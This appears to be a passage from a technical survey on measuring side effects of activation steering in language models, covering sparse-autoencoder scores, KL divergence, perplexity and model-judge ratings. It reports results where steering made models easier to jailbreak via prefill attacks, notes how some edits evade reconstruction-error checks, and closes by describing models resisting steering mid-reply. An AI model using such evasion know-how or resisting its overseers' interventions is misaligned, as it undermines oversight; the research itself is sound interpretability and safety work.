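An edit that leaves the latents unchanged can be hard to notice from the reconstruction error, which may rise only slightly or even fall. Suppose an activation's squared error is 53% of its squared distance from the mean, and the edit is a tenth as long as the activation's distance from the mean. If the edit is perpendicular to the existing error, the squared error rises to 54% of the original squared distance. If the edit points against the existing error, the squared error falls.

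Ordinary changes of wording can switch off many latents. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" in a fixed sentence. Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun. In Gemma 3 270M, among the lost latents that had been active at earlier layers, about 80% had inputs on the noun that were close to zero rather than strongly negative. An edit that switches off a third of the active latents may therefore be no more drastic than adding an adjective.

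Bolik and colleagues also edited activations directly, by adding random combinations of up to 2,000 decoder directions, each combination scaled to the length of the activation, and encoded the result. In the Gemma models, combinations with only positive weights switched off about as many latents at some layers as adding an adjective did, and other combinations usually switched off fewer. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, every kind of combination switched off many. So on Gemma, the share of latents switched off cannot reliably distinguish a random edit as large as the activation from an added adjective. The experiment did not count newly active latents, so L0 might still have distinguished the two.

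### Encoding a steering vector by itself

The scores above apply to the full steered activation, h + αv. Some researchers have instead passed the steering vector v alone through an SAE to find out which concepts it contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show why the result is misleading in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They extracted a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of contrasting prompts at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

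The SAE's output for the steering vector v was almost the same as for a vector of zeros. The strongest latent had a value of 95.04 for v and 89.06 for the zero vector, and the next had 36.34 and 35.94. The zero vector's values come entirely from the encoder's bias, b_enc. Natural activations share a large component whatever the text, and the bias offsets it. Because v is the difference between two sets of activations, it lacks that component, and the bias alone activates latents. Scaling v up to the length of a natural activation does not restore the component.

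SAEs also cannot represent negative amounts of a latent. Of the latents that fired on positive or negative prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative ones, so a faithful description of v would give them negative values. The SAE gives them zero instead, and sometimes wrongly activates other latents. For example, latent 14004 fired on the negative prompts, and latent 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.82). Encoding v activated latent 3517, which rarely fired on either kind of prompt.

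Neither finding shows that a *steered activation* is outside the range an SAE can handle. For the full activation, the input to latent i is

w_i·(h + αv) + b_i = (w_i·h + b_i) + α w_i·v

The bracket on the right is the latent's ordinary input, in which h supplies the component that the bias offsets. This removes the bias problem but only reduces the sign problem. A negative push visibly lowers a latent that was already active, but a latent that was already at zero stays at zero. The push can also still activate a latent that points the opposite way.

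Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting their latents. The SAE then receives only natural inputs, and differences can be negative, but each difference contains two SAE errors. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes recent steering methods that also encode activations before comparing them.

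Sparse Activation Steering uses such a difference to edit an activation. In the version that *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes, the method encodes the activation, adds the difference to its latents, decodes the result and adds back the original reconstruction error. If encoding the edited activation recovers the altered latents, its reconstruction error is the same as the original activation's, so the method passes a test of reconstruction error by construction.

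Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, train a small SAE, with 16 latents and no decoder bias, on differences between activations. They compute each difference by matching an activation from the positive dataset with a similar one from the negative dataset and subtracting. In seven of eight comparisons, the SAE directions they kept had more consistent effects on the model's replies than the difference in means, although part of the gain came from using language-model judges to select them. Because an SAE of this kind is trained only on differences and not on whole activations, it can help explain a steering vector but cannot test a steered activation.

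### Dense latents

L0 counts all latents equally, but some fire on a large share of all tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, provide good evidence that these dense latents are not artefacts of SAE training that could reasonably be left out of the count. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the subspace spanned by the latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. A new SAE trained on what remained learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by the same number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, so the density seems to come from the activations themselves.

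Many dense latents also have identifiable functions. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, which is a good reason to match token positions in the baseline. Others help control how evenly the model spreads its next-token probabilities. Removing some of these latents changed that spread much more than removing random ones did. Leaving dense latents out of the count could therefore hide an edit that changes the model's confidence.

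Even with dense latents included, the count of active latents (L0) could miss a change in what the model writes about. Dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, because it takes two non-negative latents to cover both halves of one line. Pushing an activation from one half to the other switches one latent off and its partner on, so L0 stays the same. Sun and colleagues steered along such pairs. In one text, one latent of a pair fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. For several pairs, steering reliably moved the model's continuation towards the topic that the chosen latent had marked in that text.

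The energy score gives a negative weight, log((1 − p_i)/p_i), to any latent that fires on more than half of the training examples, so raising that latent lowers the score. A strong push along the latent's direction could therefore make an activation look *more* ordinary.

Some dense latents mainly rebuild the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. In many models this direction dominates because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan show how this hides reconstruction error. If the first component accounts for a share w₁ of the variance, then

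FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_content

where FVU_PC1 is the unexplained fraction along that component and FVU_content is the unexplained fraction of everything else. SAEs rebuild the first component almost perfectly, so the total is close to (1 − w₁) FVU_content. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance while leaving 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. If an edit doubled the error outside that component, the explained share would fall only to about 99.93%.

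The fix is to remove the first component from both the error and the activation before dividing. Leaving out the first token is simpler but less reliable. It cut the component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share in Qwen-2.5-7B was still 99.7%.

### Curved concepts

An SAE can reconstruct an activation with low error even if no text could produce that activation. Apart from the decoder's bias, every reconstruction is a sum of decoder directions with non-negative weights, so the possible reconstructions form a cone. Multiplying a latent's value by fifteen, as in the experiments that Grant and colleagues cite, keeps the weights non-negative and so stays within the cone. If the encoder registers the larger value and nothing else changes, L0 and the absolute error stay the same, and the relative error typically falls because the activation is longer. Comparing each latent's value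 with its natural range would detect such an edit.

The same gap arises when a concept has a curved shape. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for days of the week form a loop, and those for colours a curved surface. Moving an activation from one day's average to the next changed the output probabilities smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this structure. They also trained five types of SAE on the same layer. Individual latents covered short stretches of a curve and together approximated it piece by piece. None of the SAEs represented a whole curve with a small, fixed group of latents.

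As a simplified case, suppose the loop is a circle of radius one in a plane, with seven decoder directions spaced evenly around it. Any point in the sector between two neighbouring directions is a non-negative combination of those two, so the seven together cover the whole plane. An ideal encoder could therefore rebuild a point on the circle, a point halfway to the centre, or a point at ten times the radius equally well, with no error and at most two latents.

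Counting the latents that an edit changes can make a worse edit look better. Moving an activation along the loop from Wednesday to Saturday switches some latents off and others on. Amplifying a single Wednesday latent changes only that latent, but according to Bhalla and colleagues it pushes the activation off the loop, which may be why steering with single latents is often unreliable.

### A named list of changes

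SAE scores have practical advantages over distances. With a ready-made SAE, scoring an activation takes one pass through the encoder and one through the decoder, whereas a nearest-neighbour distance requires a search through a reference set. Each token also gets its own score, so a researcher can see where in a reply the edited activations become unusual.

SAE scores also need no labelled data. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses the SAE's reconstruction error (FVU) on image inputs to decide whether to steer. Without this check, steering substantially reduced accuracy on some datasets that the SAE reconstructed poorly. In that study, the error showed whether the SAE suited the input, which is useful to know before using the same SAE to judge an edit.

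The main advantage of an SAE is that it can list which latents changed, often with a readable description of each. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses such lists to study how far an edit spreads. For 300 latents in each of four models, Duan added the latent's decoder direction with a strength of one and encoded the activations at a later layer. Spread is measured as the number of latents at the later layer that moved by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the model's output scores. The division keeps a latent from getting a low spread score merely because it has little effect.

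Part of this spread comes from overlap between latents' directions. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), adding one latent's direction shifts an overlapping latent by about the steering strength times the cosine between their directions. At a strength of 50, a cosine of 0.1 gives a shift of 5. Duan found that such statistics, which are available before any steering, help predict which latents will disturb others. On new text, the latents predicted to cause less disturbance did disturb fewer others for the same effect in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. The benefit was partial in Gemma-2-2B and unconfirmed in Pythia-70M.

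The latents in such a list depend more on the random starting point of SAE training than the scores do. Suresh and colleagues report that L0 and reconstruction error barely depend on it. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different starting points, and on average 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in another run. In the five models where the problem was worst, an average of only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents would have had no match. A claim that an edit changed a particular latent is therefore much stronger if a second SAE, trained from another starting point, has a matching latent that also changes.

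## KL divergence of the model's predictions

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much an edit changes the model's predictions, whereas distances and autoencoder scores are computed from the edited activation itself. KL divergence therefore helps show whether the model still produces ordinary output after the edit. The researcher runs the model on the same text with and without the edit and compares the two sets of next-token probabilities. This requires neither a reference set nor a second network.

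### The formula and two examples

If the original model gives token i the probability p_i and the edited model gives it q_i, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and an edit moves their probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1):

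0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0 ≈ 0.108 − 0.081 = 0.027 nats

Another edit moves them from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4):

0 + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.555 − 0.139 = 0.42 nats

For a sense of scale, turning an even choice between two tokens into a 71–29 choice costs 0.1 nats.

The order of p and q matters. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and an edit raises the probability of one from one in a million under the original model (p) to a half under the edited model (q). KL(p‖q) is then about 0.69 nats, while KL(q‖p) is about 6.2. KL(q‖p) much more heavily penalizes an edit that makes the model produce something it would almost never have produced. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses KL(p‖q), while *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) uses KL(q‖p). The two nearly agree for small edits,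 but for large ones readers should check the direction before comparing figures.

Each token position gives its own KL, so a paper also has to say how it averages them. The simplest way is to run both models over the same fixed text. This leaves out the contexts that the edited model would create for itself, such as a loop it has begun to repeat. For whole replies, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use the chain rule:

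KL(edited‖original) = Σ_t E[KL at position t]

The expectation is over text that the edited model has written up to position t.

Averaging the KL over a long reply can hide a large change at the start. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), the KL between steered and unsteered models peaks at the first few tokens and then settles. If the KL is 2 nats at each of the first three tokens and 0.01 at each of the other 97, the average is only 0.07 nats, even though those three tokens may determine whether the model refuses.

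### Why the loss can miss a change

A model's loss on a token is −ln of the probability it gave to the correct next token. Suppose the first token in the second example is the correct one. Its probability is 0.5 before and after the edit, so the loss stays at 0.69. The KL is 0.42 because it also counts the other two tokens, whose probabilities have swapped. The change would be noticeable in samples from the edited model, where the third token now appears four times as often.

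The two measures are closely related. If the second token had been correct, the loss would have risen by 1.39, and if the third had been correct, it would have fallen by 1.39. Weighting these changes by the original probabilities gives

0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.1 × 1.39 ≈ 0.42

which is the KL. In general, KL(p‖q) is the average change in loss when the next token is drawn from the original model's own predictions. Human text follows other probabilities, so there the average change in loss can be smaller than the KL, or even negative. An edit that makes the model a *better* predictor lowers the loss but still has a positive KL.

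The change in loss can therefore show whether an edit damages prediction, but testing whether the edit leaves the model's predictions unchanged calls for KL. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, has the same limitation as the loss. KL, however, doesn't account for what tokens mean, so moving probability from "big" to "large" can raise it as much as moving the same amount from "alive" to "dead".

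### Why edits of equal length differ in effect

For small edits, a simple approximation shows what determines the KL. Suppose an edit changes the logit of token i (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) by δ_i. Then

KL(p‖q) = ln Σ p_i e^{δ_i} − Σ p_i δ_i

When the logit changes δ_i are small, the KL divergence is close to half their variance under the original probabilities, as Entesari and colleagues point out. Raising every logit by the same amount adds nothing to the divergence, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the two worked examples, the approximation gives 0.024 and 0.39 nats, compared with exact values of 0.027 and 0.42.

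Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, carry this back to the layer where the edit takes place. Let J be the matrix of slopes that says how the final activation responds to small changes in the edited one, and let W be the matrix that turns the final activation into logits. Adding αv then changes the logits by about αWJv, so

KL ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv, with F = JᵀWᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)WJ

F is the Fisher information of the next-token probabilities with respect to the activation, rather than the more usual model parameters. The formula implies that doubling a small steering strength roughly quadruples the KL, and that two steering vectors of the same length can produce very different KLs, because vᵀFv also depends on the direction of v.

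The model's predictions are much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues computed F exactly and found that its largest eigenvalue was tens of millions of times its smallest. By their measure of effective rank, the number of sensitive directions was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they had to approximate F, and the typical effective rank at early and middle layers was about three to six out of 4,096.

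Suppose that only five of 4,096 directions affect the model's predictions, and that they do so equally. A random edit has on average 5/4,096 of its squared length in those directions, so its KL divergence is about 800 times smaller than that of an equally long edit entirely within them. Both edits would move the activations the same Fréchet distance and the same earth mover's distance from the unsteered activations.

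The approximation is accurate only for small steps, and steering often uses large ones. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than the longest step for which they could guarantee the formula's accuracy. The direction it gave was still almost identical to the best one. The formula therefore seems more reliable for choosing a direction than for predicting the KL, which can be measured with only one extra run of the model.

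### A measure of change

KL divergence measures how much an edit changed the model's predictions. It doesn't establish whether the edited activation is in distribution, because a natural activation can change the predictions a great deal and an unnatural one can leave them almost the same.

If the later layers ignore a direction, an edit along it can push the activation a hundred standard deviations from anything that text produces, and the KL will still be zero. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) notes that F can be degenerate, so some directions have no effect in the small-edit formula. The eigenvalues of F in GPT-2 Small suggest that many other directions have almost no effect. A KL of zero at the next token also doesn't rule out effects at later positions, which may still read the edited activation through attention.

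Conversely, the KL can be large even when every number in the new activation came from ordinary text. Variengien and Winsor's patch used such an activation to make a model answer another prompt's question. If the correct answer to the original question had a probability of 0.9 before such a patch and 0.01 after it, the KL would be at least 3.8 nats, nine times the larger of the two worked examples.

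A large KL may also be intended, since an edit with a KL of zero on its target prompts has failed. For example, if steering makes a model refuse a request that it used to answer, the first word of the reply has to change, and the KL on that prompt will be high.

### Prompts where the edit should do nothing

KL is a useful measure of side effects on prompts where the intervention should change nothing. For a vector meant to reduce flattery, these might be encyclopaedia sentences or requests for a recipe. Sadeghi and Becker average the KL after 200 neutral sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compare steering vectors at strengths that give the same average. This stops a vector from looking better just because it disturbs the model more. At equal KL, the directions that best detected true statements had only 21% to 64% as much steering effect on truthfulness as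 the difference in means. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses a bound on the KL to set the steering strength.

A version of the test also works on target prompts if the researcher can list the tokens that an edit is supposed to affect. For an edit that turns "run" into "runs", Wang and colleagues remove the targeted verb forms from both sets of predictions, rescale the rest to sum to one, and compute the KL on what remains. With the same measure, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) finds less off-target change when steering follows the geometry of the output probabilities than when it adds a fixed vector. The measure hardly works for an edit that targets flattery, because there is no list of flattery tokens to remove.

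#### Two kinds of random control

An average KL of 0.1 nats on neutral prompts is hard to interpret without a baseline. A norm-matched random control provides one. The researcher adds random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, at the same layer and positions, and measures their KL on the same prompts. If the random vectors also give about 0.1, the disturbance comes from the steering vector's length rather than its direction. If they give 0.001, the steering vector points in a direction that the later layers use even on unrelated text. The second result should be common, because few directions affect the output much. A steering vector that has a strong effect on its target but disturbs neutral prompts no more than random vectors do is therefore unusually selective.

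*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) argues that a norm-matched control is less suitable for judging the intended effect, because most random vectors hardly affect the output and are easy to outperform. It matches the vectors by KL instead, scaling each one until it produces a divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 nats over 16 tokens on neutral prompts. In Qwen3-14B, a vector against sycophancy was compared with 320 random directions matched this way. None equalled the vector's effect, but on average they produced 26.5% of it. So the vector did something specific, but equally disruptive random directions could account for about a quarter of its apparent success.

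Sadeghi and Becker found a similar pattern when they steered three models towards saying "I don't know". On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Steering along random directions with the same KL divergence raised abstentions by 7, 9 and 1 points.

#### Tails

The mean can also hide rare but serious damage. Suppose one edit changes 980 of 1,000 neutral prompts by 0.001 nats and the other 20 by 2.5 nats, while another edit changes all 1,000 by 0.051 nats. Both edits average about 0.051 nats, but the first badly disrupts one prompt in fifty. That disruption shows up in the 99th percentile, which is 2.5 nats for the first edit and 0.051 for the second. Papers should report the 95th and 99th percentiles alongside the mean, for both prompts and individual tokens.

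Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs. In the sycophancy test by Luo, Liang and Xuan, the vector raised the behaviour score by an average of 4.2 over 128 items, but on the seventh-worst item the score fell by 1.5. This seventh-worst result was no better than that of the random controls, although the test may have had too little power to detect a difference.

#### Which prompts count as neutral

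A low KL on neutral prompts is evidence only about similar prompts. Sadeghi and Becker warn that two edits with equal KL on neutral text may disrupt other tasks by different amounts. Wikipedia sentences, for instance, contain no harmful requests, so KL measured on them can miss a change in how the model responds to such requests. *Steering Externalities* reports that steering a model merely to comply more readily, or to answer in JSON format, makes it easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers.

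Researchers also can't tell which behaviours are at risk from the similarity of steering vectors alone. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others, and similarity between directions explained at most 23% of these effects. The test set should therefore include both prompts close to the target and prompts where a change would be dangerous, with KL divergence reported separately for each group.

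### Training the side effect down

If KL on harmless prompts measures a side effect, one can also train a model to reduce it. Stickland and colleagues tried this early on with a method they call KL-then-steer (KTS). It leaves the steering vector alone and changes the model that receives it. For Llama-2-7B-chat, they:

1. took a batch of ordinary requests from a training set of 200,000 examples;
2. built a steering vector by contrasting sentences about a bad concept, such as crime, with sentences about a benign one, such as tennis;
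3. added it at a random strength, positive or negative, and trained the model to minimise KL(steered‖original), where "original" is the untrained model without steering;
4. left out the steering vector on one batch in eight, which helped the model keep its abilities when unsteered.

Stickland and colleagues then steered the trained model with a vector for harmlessness. This training could teach a model to ignore steering altogether, but steering still worked on jailbreak prompts. They attribute this to the training requests being very different from jailbreak prompts.

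One of the tests was a prefill attack, which forces the model's reply to begin with the opening of a harmful answer. The measure of helpfulness was the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 rates out of ten.

| Model | Steering strength | Successful prefill attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 74% | 4.67 |
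| KTS | 0 | 90% | 6.63 |
| KTS | −0.5 | 88% | 6.43 |
| KTS | −0.75 | 74% | 5.17 |

At the strongest setting, KTS gave the same protection as steering the original model and scored half a point higher on MT-Bench, recovering about a quarter of the helpfulness lost to steering. At the milder setting, KTS recovered most of the loss, but steering gave little protection against this attack.

The paper's headline figure, a 44% reduction in jailbreaks, comes from combining KTS with separate safety fine-tuning. Without the fine-tuning, the strongest steering lowered the KTS model's jailbreak success rate from 20.4% to 17.6% on the paper's main benchmark, which uses ordinary jailbreak prompts. The same steering lowered the original model's rate from 20.3% to 17.6%. So KTS reduced the helpfulness lost to steering but did not improve safety.

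The benefit did carry over to sycophancy, a behaviour the model had not been specifically trained on. When Stickland and colleagues steered against sycophancy at the highest strength, the same trained model chose the user's suggested answer 22% of the time and was 39% accurate, compared with 28% and 33% for the original model under the same steering.

MT-Bench was a good choice of measure because the training had already optimised for low KL on ordinary requests. KTS also illustrates the difference between how much steering changes a model's predictions and how natural the steered activations are. The steering vector still moves activations to values that text does not produce, but the trained model's predictions change less as a result.

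*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the training to prompts where steering is dangerous. It replaces one MLP with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP through sparse latents. It trains the transcoder so that steering still has its intended effect, while predictions on harmful requests stay close to the original model's, as measured by KL. Another KL term keeps the unsteered model close to the original.

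They then steered the models towards corrigibility and tested them on harmful requests from three datasets that they had not used in training. On Gemma-3-4B, one kind of steering vector raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 11% to 42% without the transcoder, but only to 14% with it. The transcoder left the intended effect nearly unchanged. On Llama-3.1-8B, the transcoder made the same kind of vector safer and more effective, but it brought no clear gain in safety for another kind, which already had its own safety objective.

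Other researchers use F to find a less disruptive edit without changing the model. Entesari and colleagues optimise steering vectors to maximise a reward minus a penalty proportional to ½uᵀFu, where u is the edit. Their method's answers had the highest average reward in six of seven comparisons. Wang and colleagues solve directly for the edit that achieves a given change in a concept at the lowest predicted KL. In GPT-2 Small, the typical off-target KL of five existing methods was 1.4 to 6.5 times higher than their method's for the same change in the concept. This test is partly circular because the method chooses its edits using an approximation of KL and is then scored by KL. The result shows that the approximation works at practical edit strengths, but a separate test of behaviour would be better evidence of fewer side effects.

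According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which combines eleven measures of side effects, no activation steering method yet offers a consistently better trade-off than asking for the behaviour in the prompt.

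## Perplexity and judged fluency

An edited model can have a high KL divergence and still write well. To check whether the edit has made the writing worse, researchers usually report perplexity or a rating from another language model, or both. They use "perplexity" for two measurements that serve different purposes.

### Two measurements with one name

One measurement tests how well the edited model predicts text that people wrote. If x₁, …, x_T are the tokens of a fixed passage and q is the edited model's probability for each, then

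PPL_fixed = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln q(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}))

A perplexity of 10 means the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens was 0.1. Comparing the edited model's perplexity with the unedited model's on the same passage shows whether the edit has made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

For the other measurement, the edited model writes a text y₁, …, y_T, and an unedited model with probabilities p scores it:

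PPL_gen = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(y_t | y₁ … y_{t−1}))

This shows how predictable the edited model's writing is to a model without the edit.

PPL_fixed and judged fluency can disagree because PPL_fixed, like KL on a fixed text, does not measure how the edited model continues text it has generated. If an edit makes a model repeat a phrase forever once it has written it twice, PPL_fixed will hardly change, even though many of the model's replies may be useless.

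### How a loop can score better than prose

PPL_gen has a different weakness, which is that it favors repetitive text. After a phrase has occurred several times in a row, an unedited model also gives a high probability to another repetition. If each token of a loop has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Ordinary prose might have a perplexity of 10, and lower is supposed to be better.

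The link with KL divergence explains why. For text sampled from the edited model's own probabilities, the expected loss per token under the unedited model is

H(q) + KL(q‖p)

and PPL_gen is roughly the exponential of this sum. H(q) is the entropy of the edited model's predictions, which is high when many tokens are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain. An edit can therefore lower PPL_gen just by making the text less varied. In the example, unedited prose has an entropy of 2.3 nats and a KL of zero. A loop that the edited model writes with near certainty has an entropy of almost zero and a KL of 0.1 nats. The KL has gone up, but the perplexity has fallen from 10 to 1.1.

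In real text too, lower perplexity does not always mean greater fluency. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the perplexities OLMo2-13B assigned to several continuations. The two lowest were for a continuation made of repetitions and one with very simple vocabulary and structure. The highest was for a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound.

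Perplexity can also fall before it rises as control gets stronger. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) studies a method that pushes a model towards a given text's style by changing its output scores rather than its activations. For *Don Quixote*, perplexity under the base model fell from 43.4 without control to 21.1 at a strength of 0.1, then rose above 1,500 at 0.8. A researcher who tested only the two lowest settings might conclude that the control had improved the writing.

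Repetition can lower or raise perplexity, so papers should report a repetition rate alongside it. When *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B away from toxic language, perplexity and repetition both rose with the share of tokens steered.

### Settings that change the number

Sampling temperature changes PPL_gen even without an edit, because a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. Suppose a model's probabilities at every step are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The expected loss of text sampled at temperature 1 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.2, compared with 1.6 at temperature 0.5 and 1.4 if the model always picks the most likely token. A comparison of steered and unsteered text therefore needs to use the same temperature for both.

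Length affects perplexity because, as with KL, averaging over a long text can dilute a bad start. Suppose a steered reply opens with ten bizarre tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, and then falls into a loop where each token has a probability of 0.9. Its perplexity is 10.7 after 30 tokens and 1.6 after 200. Short texts also tend to have higher perplexity because the scoring model has little context and a single unexpected word raises the average more. Steering can change the length of replies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making replies more compassionate lengthened them from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths. Cutting all replies to the same length before scoring removes this difference.

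Perplexities from different scoring models are not comparable, partly because models split text into tokens differently. If two models assign the same passage a total loss of 230 nats, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 115, the perplexities are 10 and 7.4.

As with KL, part of a rise in PPL_gen may be intended, because the unsteered model gives a low probability to things it would not have said. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* therefore gives the unsteered model a system prompt asking for the target behaviour before it scores the steered reply. The baseline is the perplexity of that model's own replies under the same prompt. I think this is the best version of the measurement, because it removes much of the penalty for the intended change.

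Without such a baseline, a modest rise in perplexity is hard to interpret. *VISPA* (2026), a method for steering models towards different human values, raised perplexity from 13.98 to 16.05 (15%, or 0.14 nats per token), which the paper describes as minimal degradation. The increase could come from slightly worse writing or from the values the steering was meant to express. The paper also reports rates of repetition and gibberish, which are more direct evidence about the writing.

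### Ratings from a language-model judge

A judge is a language model that reads the steered text and rates it according to written instructions. Unlike perplexity, a rating can directly penalise text that repeats in a loop. The instructions can also separate style from content. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o rated writing quality from 1 to 5, with instructions to disregard the topic. Steering lowered the rating by less than 0.2 points and raised mean perplexity by 0.2 to 0.3, so both measures showed only slight degradation.

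*AxBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark for steering methods, combines three ratings from GPT-4o mini: whether the text contains the target concept (c), whether it is a relevant answer to the instruction (r), and whether it is fluent (f). Each is 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. This prevents a method from scoring well with fluent text that ignores the concept, or with text that just repeats the concept's name.

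The combined score loses detail. A single reply can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, and 19 of the 27 possible combinations of ratings score 0. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept gets the same 0 as gibberish. A score of 1.5 can mean that the text is slightly awkward or that the concept is barely present. Averaging loses more detail, since a mean of 1 could come from replies that all score 1 or from an even mix of 0s and 2s. Anyone using the benchmark to assess side effects should look at the fluency ratings separately.

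Two design choices also limit what the benchmark can detect. Replies are only 128 tokens long, so it misses any later deterioration. It also tries 14 steering strengths and picks the best by the same combined score, so the result describes a method at its most favourable strength and does not show how quickly the text degrades beyond it. *AxBench* ranked SAE steering low, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that ranking using the same ratings. The 2026 paper also prints randomly chosen steered replies to check for obvious flaws in the benchmark, an easy precaution that other papers could copy.

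Judges often agree with people on average. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate 100 outputs from each of four edited models for coherence, defined as grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. The correlation between these ratings and those of their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, ranged from 0.71 to 0.94. But individual ratings can still be badly wrong. The judge gave a 5 to a Gemma-2-2B output with ordinary, if repetitive, sentences about practising yoga, and also to one from a stronger version of the edit that breaks down into repeating the word "initially". A high correlation over outputs that range from normal to broken therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge can distinguish moderate damage from severe damage.

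### Where degradation sets in

Plotting perplexity against steering strength is more informative than reporting it at one chosen strength. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, steered six Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The aim was to make them judge an argument by its logic and not by whether its conclusion sounds plausible. A small network predicts the activation â that the model would have if letters replaced the content words, and the edit blends it in:

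h′ = (1 − α)h + αâ

The strength α rises along the prompt to a maximum between 0 and 1. On mC4, a multilingual collection of web text, PPL_fixed rose by at most 5% at maximum strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6, where the models reasoned best. It rose by more than 10% only at maximum strengths of 0.8 or higher. Maraia and colleagues had picked the best strengths by accuracy on logic problems, so perplexity was a separate check, but it was incomplete because accuracy on factual exam questions also fell as the strength grew.

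Other edits have a much sharper threshold. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steers a model away from deception at layers 19 to 32 on every token. The table gives the steered model's PPL_fixed on WikiText-2 for directions that suppress fabrication. Some of these directions come from activations at the last prompt token and others from activations during the response.

| Type of deception | Source of direction | Strength −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
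|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Last prompt token | 5.23 | 7.28 | 13.85 |
| Instructed | Response tokens | 7.99 | 48.17 | 276 |
| Spontaneous | Last prompt token | 5.46 | 8.11 | 14.64 |
| Spontaneous | Response tokens | 7.62 | 44.13 | 401 |

For the prompt directions, most of the increase in perplexity came between −1 and −1.5. For the response directions, perplexity was already about six times as high at −1 as at −0.5. The response directions changed the behaviour less, even though they raised perplexity more. Random vectors left perplexity near its baseline, as one would expect if the model's predictions are sensitive to only a few directions.

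The strength at which degradation starts therefore depends on the direction, the layers, the units in which a paper measures strength, and how many tokens the edit affects. *A Coin Flip Per Token* reports that the best strength tends to rise as the share of steered tokens falls.

### Endogenous steering resistance

Even a flat curve would not show that the activations are natural. The clearest evidence comes from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026). They found that a model steered off topic sometimes interrupts itself, with words such as "wait, that's not right", and returns to the question while the steering continues. They call this endogenous steering resistance (ESR).

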